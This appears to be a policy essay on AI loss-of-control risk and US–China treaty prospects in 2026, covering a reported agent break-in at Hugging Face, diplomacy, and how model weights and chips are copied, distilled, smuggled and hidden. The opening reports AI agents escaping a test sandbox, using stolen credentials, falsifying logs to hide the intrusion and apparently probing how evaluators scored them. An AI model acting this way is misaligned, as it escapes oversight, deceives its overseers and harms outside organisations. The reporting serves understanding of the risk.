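Until 2026, people who warned about loss of control mostly cited thought experiments and laboratory tests. From July of that year, they could cite a real incident. OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit security flaws. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test.

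About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not designed for communication between agents, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Nearly 700 took part in the break-in and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, based on a Reuters story. According to early accounts, the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluators scored it.

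On 21 September a panel of 40 scientists appointed by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the incident. The panel considers control lost once people can no longer reliably steer, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory." The panel thinks the immediate lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. It worries more that current training methods may give agents goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but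 it doesn't treat the uncertainty about one as a sign of safety.

The incident shows that a developer can lose track of its own system, and that the system can then harm outsiders, possibly in other countries. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. But people did stop the agents, and a sceptical government can blame it all on one American company's carelessness. The incident is therefore better evidence of a shared interest in preventing accidents than of a shared fear of extinction. It also shows that a promise to report incidents can be hard to keep. While OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible, no government could have told a rival where the attack came from.

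### What the public and scientists think

AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

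In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. American voters might therefore accept a limit on AI more readily than politicians' talk of a race suggests. But neither question was about a treaty, and about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted human control. Respondents could also have said AI was moving too fast because they feared only unemployment, or only extinction.

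Chinese opinion is harder to gauge. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos polls online, so its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and people there may be guarded about topics the government cares about. The question also measures enthusiasm for products, and people who like a chatbot may still want a government to keep more powerful systems under control.

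Some of China's best-known computer scientists have signed warnings about AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, met Bengio and other Western researchers in Beijing in March 2024 and signed a joint statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Zhang had also signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The worry therefore isn't only Western, but these signatures don't show how common it is among Chinese scientists, since people who disagree don't come to such meetings. None of the signatories decides Chinese policy.

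### Letters and declarations

Open letters have made increasingly specific requests. The 2023 statement asked only for attention to the risk. In September 2025 more than 300 prominent people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to ban unacceptable risks. It sought an international agreement by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). By early December 2026 governments had not reached one. In October 2025 another letter asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. That letter gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

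The letter "Pacing the Frontier", of 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of whom worked at companies that build the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total passed 1,200 a day later. Signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

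Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters the next day that pacing AI as models get more capable was "in everyone's interest". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Those with the most to gain from racing thus accept that they share an interest in restraint, but that they can't act on it without a way to hold their rivals to the same restraint.

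The signatories know the technology better than most politicians do, and by signing they risked inviting rules on their own work. But a leading company can also benefit from rules that stop others from catching up. Wagman thought it was reasonable to suspect this motive until September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about self-improving AI and Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, citing the Hugging Face break-in. She now finds it much harder to dismiss the companies' concern. The number of signatures is weak evidence of what most employees think, since only those who agreed with the letter signed it.

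Some governments made stronger statements. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the United Nations on 21 September. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Union were the first to sign it, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They wanted companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain levels of ability. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to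 oversee AI development* (2026).

The declaration does not bind its signatories, create an agency or define the levels of ability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The governments that signed have little advanced AI to give up, and they might gain a say over a technology they depend on others to supply.

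The organisers focused on dangers narrower than extinction, evidently because they thought these would attract more governments. Stubb said that he and Støre did not take a doomsday view, and named three worries: biological weapons made with AI, cyberattacks by AI agents and the lethal use of autonomous systems. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report, adds that Stubb thought some safeguards would serve both American and Chinese interests and that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown.

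The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, and companies can carry on in the meantime. AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing their existing laws and making developers liable. National laws could come sooner than a treaty, but European and American courts have little power over a laboratory in China, and a competitor there would gain from rules that applied only to Western companies.

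### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi, who lead the two governments that matter most for a treaty, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng talked for about eight hours in New York, including about how to notify each other of AI incidents.

After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of any ability level. The dialogue would next meet by November. Both governments confirmed that they would also open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI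 tensions*, points out that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News found no major breakthrough but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

People compared the channel to the 1963 hotline, but the Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian commentary, argues that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and that no such shared definition exists for an AI incident. Specialists told VOA what might count as one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent entering computer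 systems in either country without permission. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident must be before one government tells the other.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. Both governments want to hear about the other's accidents, but neither wants to admit to an attack, and the victim often can't tell which one it has suffered. A government might then blame its rival, as Bessent did in November when he said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, although American models had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier.

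On 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). On the same day Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that neither government had given details of what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

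The military understanding is vague. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This broad aim includes no rule for armies. One of Bessent's two sentences also covers "any" military decision while the other covers only "major" actions, so a small drone strike might fall under the first but not the second.

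Human "involvement" may also mean little human control, since an officer who approves an AI system's list of targets in a few seconds is involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

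These commitments can be compared with a treaty that limits AI on three points: whether they limit anything, whether anyone can check compliance, and whether violators face a penalty.

| Commitment in 2026 | Limits anything? | Can anyone check? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September | No. The signatories ask for testing and for talks on an institution. | Not yet. The proposed institution would do the checking. | None |
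| US–China dialogue, September | No. The two governments promise to talk. | Yes, each knows whether the other turns up. | None announced |
| US–China incident channel, September | No. It carries warnings and has no agreed trigger. | Hardly. Silence may mean that nothing happened. | None announced |
| Human control of military decisions, November | Yes on paper, for AI acting alone in major military actions. | No method announced | None announced |
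| "Joint guardrails", November | Unknown, as neither government has described them. | Unknown | Unknown |

States usually keep shallow commitments like these, and would probably keep these even without penalties. The commitments are consistent with an interest in avoiding accidents and misunderstandings. None of them requires either government to build less AI, so they don't test the argument that fear of extinction would persuade rivals to hold back.

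Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He says the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reasons to keep competing. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would have settled for a first conversation about how each country sees those risks.

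### Whether the two governments believe in the danger

Trump's statements about AI varied between September and November. In September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote before the summit that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is." He compared giving up AI development to killing the goose that lays the golden eggs and warned that the United States must not lose the race to China, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing NBC News. In November he said of superintelligence (SI), "Problem is, it may be too super." He told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. But he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" and said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

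The president had reasons other than the risk of extinction to change his tone. KJZZ mentions technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters in both parties who opposed building data centres without limit. AP-NORC found in September that only 31% of adults approved of how he was handling AI. A president who says he is worried because voters are worried may still sign an agreement, but he may also lose interest when they do.

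China's foreign ministry has criticised "fear-mongering" about AI while also calling for stronger safeguards. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day he said that China took the risks of AI seriously and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also quotes him on a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities released that Monday.

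The two remarks are consistent if China objects to who would gain from a slowdown. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and to tighten controls on the export of advanced chips to China. A pause on those terms would keep China in second place. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. China's refusal is therefore weak evidence that its leaders doubt the danger, because a government that feared AI but was behind would also have rejected the offer.

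The two governments may also have different dangers in mind when they speak of control. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, recently warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, which cites Bloomberg. In practice, ideological stability concerns what chatbots tell Chinese citizens, which Beijing regulates strictly. Vesti adds that Beijing is not yet willing to accept outside limits on development. The two governments could therefore agree that AI must stay "under human control" while one means control over what chatbots say and the other means control over drones.

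Governments may believe AI is dangerous even when spending on it far exceeds spending on safety, though some people infer otherwise. Chatham House reports that investment in AI in China was set to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion, and that private investment in the United States reached $110 billion. Britain, by comparison, promised £100 million over two years when it set up its AI safety institute in 2023. The gap shows how eager governments and companies are to have AI, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a country races even if it fully accepts the danger. With the invented payoffs of the earlier two-country game, a country had reason to cheat on a partner that kept its word until the risk from racing reached 34%. Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, so a government could agree with him completely and still prefer to race.

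Better evidence would be a government making a sacrifice that only the danger could justify. The Trump administration has shown that it will restrict AI companies. Its export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026. But those controls concern who may use a powerful model, which a government would care about even if it dismissed the risk of losing control of AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet offered to hold back its own most advanced development or to let the other side check that it has done so. Disbelief in the danger could explain this, but so could fear that the other would cheat. Governments may also be hiding their fear to get better terms.

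Uncertainty about whether rival states see AI as a shared danger matters because the less worried government determines how much checking a treaty needs. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, listed runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside climate change and inequality. He has no AI programme to restrain, so a treaty depends less on his beliefs than on those of the US and Chinese governments.

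### Why sceptics expect no enforceable deal

Chatham House calls enforceable agreements between the United States and China "politically untenable for both countries at present". It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that its government prefers very little regulation. It says China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. International bodies lack the power to enforce rules, and governments often depend on companies to tell them what AI systems can do. Chatham House therefore thinks serious governance may come only after a crisis makes inaction worse for governments than cooperation.

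Chatham House's sceptical argument about the United States holds only if Americans have nothing to fear from a Chinese accident. Domestic rules are enough to protect Americans from American companies. But if an AI that escaped from a laboratory in Beijing could kill people in Chicago, the US government would have a reason to want limits in China, and China would expect limits in America in return. The argument therefore depends on Washington not taking loss of control seriously. That may be true, but the argument would be much weaker if Washington changed its mind.

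Its objection about China is stronger, because secrets remain valuable even to a state that fears AI. A state can sincerely want a limit and still refuse to open its laboratories, much as the United States wanted missile limits but backed away from "anytime, anywhere" inspections. But the objection applies to checks that need access to model weights. Checking a limit on the number of chips in a data centre would require less access, though inspectors might still learn things that China wants to hide.

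The Hugging Face break-in is an early test of the idea that a crisis will bring governments together. Within five months of the disclosure, governments had produced a declaration at the UN, a US–China dialogue, an incident channel and a promise of guardrails. Chatham House's description of global discussions as at a standstill no longer fits. Yet the incident led to no limit on AI, and it isn't clear how much of the diplomacy would have happened without it. A worse accident might lead to more. The Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders without killing millions, and the superpowers then agreed on a hotline and a test ban. An AI crisis might not be as survivable, so it is dangerous to wait for one to bring about a treaty.

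### Confidence without trust

Wagman accepts most of the sceptics' description of the rivalry but denies that it rules out a pact. If American laboratories slowed down while China did not, the United States could lose its advantage, and China faces the same problem in reverse. Each therefore needs enough confidence that the other is also holding back, and evidence can provide it even if neither government thinks well of the other. She does not expect perfect verification, only that cheating be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, to make compliance the better choice. This is essentially the condition in Coe and Vaynman's model.

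She would also have the parties agree in advance on warning signs, and slow or pause particular kinds of development when they appeared, rather than negotiate a speed limit for AI. Her examples of warning signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, an unusual jump in computing power, and methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

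A promise to stop if warning signs appear could appeal to a government that doubts the danger, because it gives up little if it expects the signs never to appear. A worried government would gain a commitment from a government that would refuse an immediate pause. This makes the disagreement over risk less of an obstacle to signing, and it gives the Super Intelligence Dialogue something definite to discuss.

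The signs are hard to read from outside. Outsiders may be able to infer a jump in computing power from new buildings and electricity use, but only people inside a laboratory know how much research AI does there or whether a model has tried to cheat on its tests. Chatham House doubts that China will let outsiders in. Companies would have to report against their own interest, and even honest reports could come late, as OpenAI's delay in recognising its own agents at Hugging Face suggests.

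A conditional pact would also be hardest to keep when it took effect. A country whose AI had begun to speed up its own research might think it was about to win, and would then be most tempted to cheat. Its rival, knowing this, would want proof that the work had stopped before stopping its own. The two governments would need to agree on that proof, and test it, before the signs that trigger the pact appeared.

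## How AI models and chips are copied, moved and hidden in practice

To prove that it had stopped dangerous AI work, a country would have to account for files as well as buildings. Each missile that the superpowers destroyed under the INF Treaty meant there was one fewer in the world. But inspectors who watched officials delete a model would learn only that one copy was gone, because the same weights file can be in many places at once.

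Nuclear inspectors compare the uranium that entered a plant with what left it and what is still there. A shortfall suggests that someone has taken some. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so it creates no shortfall for inspectors to find.

### How long a copy takes

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (another word for weights) and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a link that carries one gigabit (10^9 bits) per second, the transfer takes

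8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

Many households can buy a connection that fast. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Russian site vc.ru. At one byte per parameter, copying it at that speed would take a little over six hours. A thief who wanted to hide among ordinary traffic could use 1% of the connection and copy the one-terabyte file in about nine days.

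Developers can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes three months to send. The limit helps a company against thieves, but it doesn't stop a government from making a hidden copy of its own model, because the government can order it lifted.

### Leaked and stolen weights

In the best-documented leaks of AI models, from 2023 and 2024, the developers could not get the files back. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an early model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it.

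There is much less evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that outsiders gained access to a model Anthropic had called too dangerous to release, apparently by guessing its location. But using a model on its owner's servers doesn't give the user the weights, and the owner can revoke access. In 2024, the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

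Model thefts may have happened despite the lack of confirmed cases, since a spy agency that succeeded would keep quiet. Under a treaty that capped training runs, a country that stole a powerful model would have it without running any computation large enough for monitors to detect.

### Models that anyone can download

Many developers publish their models' weights, so people can copy them without stealing them. Moonshot, for example, lets anyone download Kimi K3 for free. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users run such models on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they are doing, and can remove the safety restrictions. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless."

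Moonshot says that Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, and the best open-weight models are generally some months behind the best closed ones. The gap is smaller on some tasks. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, about three weeks after OpenAI released that model. Companies tend to choose tests that flatter their own products, so three weeks is probably close to the smallest gap. If the leading closed developers paused and the open-weight developers did not, the pause would keep an ability out of general circulation for only about as long as the gap.

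In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open-weight models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and others signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic's Amodei did not sign it, but he opposed a ban as protectionist and ineffective. Forlini notes that the signatories had business reasons for their view; Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open-weight models run on. Even so, a ban could stop American companies from offering Kimi K3 to customers but could not remove the copies people already had.

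The companies also argued that open weights help defenders, and the break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the requests contained real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines, so the analysis sent no stolen passwords outside the company. An attacker would have had the same privacy. A treaty that banned open-weight releases would therefore hinder defenders somewhat, and it would affect only future models.

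### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation gives a developer much of another model's ability without its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress earlier that month. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot.

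If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged a thousand words each, or roughly 6,000 bytes, they would total about 900 gigabytes, nearly the size of the trillion-parameter weights file and just as easy to move.

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, named six Chinese companies that they said had distilled American models since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said the companies spread single accounts over many internet addresses and sent requests through resellers that removed identifying details. When a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to extract reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. The agencies wrote that the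 campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying that Beijing ordered them.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This is partly true, since developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. Researchers saw no evidence for the claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, and some pointed to its technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI still accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation two months later (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

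The accusers are the Chinese companies' competitors and a rival government, so they have reasons to exaggerate. Still, the agencies specified which company had targeted which model, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they contributed to the resulting models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* concedes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own engineers.

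Distillation is easier to detect than copying, because every question passes through the owner's servers. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90–99%. But it can measure only the traffic it recognises, and the distillers may have moved to routes it hasn't found. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves.

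Distillation makes it harder for a treaty's monitors to judge a model's abilities from the size of its training run. If a country trains a small model on the answers of a large one, monitors will count only the small run. They could learn about the distillation from the large model's owner, but only if the owner were willing to tell a foreign government or an international body that outsiders had copied the model's abilities.

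### The same chips and code for different purposes

Training and inference consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, as do many scientific simulations and film recommendation systems. An engineer can use the same training program to teach a model Welsh or to stop it refusing to help with weapons, changing only the data. A plant that switches from power-station fuel to bomb material has to enrich uranium far beyond what a power station needs, and inspectors can measure the result. AI equipment shows no comparable difference between uses. Researchers are testing whether measurements such as power use can at least distinguish training from inference.

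Better methods also keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement halves every eight months, roughly the historical pace for language models, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10^25, in two years. One thousand H100s at peak speed would need more than three years for today's run and less than five months for the later one. If a treaty allowed undeclared groups of up to a thousand chips, secretly training a model this capable would be impractical when governments signed it but feasible two years later.

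In early 2025 DeepSeek seemed to show an even faster fall in the compute needed. It released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, trained with far less compute, and journalists widely quoted a training cost of $5.6 million. The US agencies say that this figure leaves out what DeepSeek paid to obtain distilled data. If they are right, part of the apparent saving came from compute that American companies had already used.

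### Training spread over many sites

Treaty inspectors could look for large buildings if dangerous projects needed them. In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same small step and then combine their corrections to the weights. For a trillion-parameter model, those corrections take up about one terabyte, as much as the weights. A step may take ten seconds, while sending a terabyte between cities at one gigabit per second takes over two hours. Developers therefore put the chips close together and connect them with very fast cables.

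In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites exchange their results and average them. With 500 steps of ten seconds each, a site works for 83 minutes between exchanges. Over a ten-gigabit link, the exchange takes 13 minutes, so the chips are idle for about a seventh of the time. Engineers can reduce the idle time further by compressing the results or by sending them while training continues.

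In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with ten billion parameters on computers on three continents. The model was about a hundredth of the size of the one in the example, and the result doesn't prove that the method would work for a leading model. However, large developers have already spread training runs over several of their own data centres with fast private connections.

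Twenty sites with 500 chips each have the same total compute as one site with 10,000, but they are harder to find because each would use only about as much electricity as a large office building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, therefore states that verifiers must rule out large, decentralised collections of chips as well as find secret data centres.

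### Smuggled chips

The United States has banned exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many chips have gone missing. This shows how hard it is for a government to track hardware when traders have a reason to hide it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China, calculated in two ways. The first method starts with court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for false allegations and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handled in a year, then adds chips that buyers obtained without going through a seller. This gave a median of about 700,000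 H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Covers | Amount | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | Recent years, as of November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts of chips | Not given |

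The three estimates with ranges are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the think tank's work. The uncertainty is large mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of it had been detected. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts SemiAnalysis's figure into about 1.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips or 2.1 million of the older H200s. Either number would exceed Epoch AI's upper limit, though SemiAnalysis did not explain how it converted chips to gigawatts.

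Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China, which is about a third of China's AI compute and roughly 3% of the world's. Running at peak speed for a month, these chips could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 65 times as much as 10,000 H100s. They belong to many buyers, so no single project has had all of them, but a government that secretly gathered even a tenth of them would have a serious AI programme.

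Some of the methods would also work against treaty inspectors. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over servers made by the American company Supermicro. About $2.5 billion worth of the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia, and prosecutors allege that the defendants sent at least $510 million worth on to China. During audits, the defendants allegedly showed substitute servers and moved identification labels onto them, which would have fooled an inspector who only counted boxes and read serial numbers. In a Taiwanese case, the accused allegedly declared Japan as the destination for servers bound for China.

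Records can also expose missing chips. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites had counted only about 86,000. The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s China loophole?* quotes Megaspeed's reply that such reports are "not supported by verifiable evidence". Customs figures show a similar gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Treaty monitors could compare records in the same way, but they would learn of missing chips months or years later.

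China never agreed to the export ban, as it would have to for a treaty. Selling banned chips is legal inside China, so Chinese sellers could advertise them openly. Under a treaty that required every party to register its chips, Chinese customs officers and police would be expected to help enforce it. The smuggling figures therefore show what private traders can do when one government is trying to stop them and the other tolerates them. A government hiding chips could do better than these traders, since it would also control the customs records.

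### Renting chips in another country

Companies can use chips without owning them. After the United States tightened its export rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies appeared to be allowed to rent time on those chips even though they couldn't buy them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had previously advised that its rules didn't cover supplying computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

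Outsiders don't know exactly how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for commercial rent, which is an upper limit on what Chinese customers could have used. Even US officials sometimes can't tell whether a developer used smuggled chips or rented them. Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for Kimi K3, either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand.

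A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. A supplier now needs a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. Data centres must find out who owns their customers, and any that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

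A customer could stay under the threshold and still use 750 H100s for a year, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. It might rent similar amounts from several providers. The rule counts data centres that share work on a project as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But each provider would have to discover that the customer was also using the others, and the customer could keep the traffic between them small by using a method like DiLoCo.

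The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems" of the kind online shops use. These run on the same dual-use chips as language models, so a provider has to either trust the customer's account of its work or examine that work closely.

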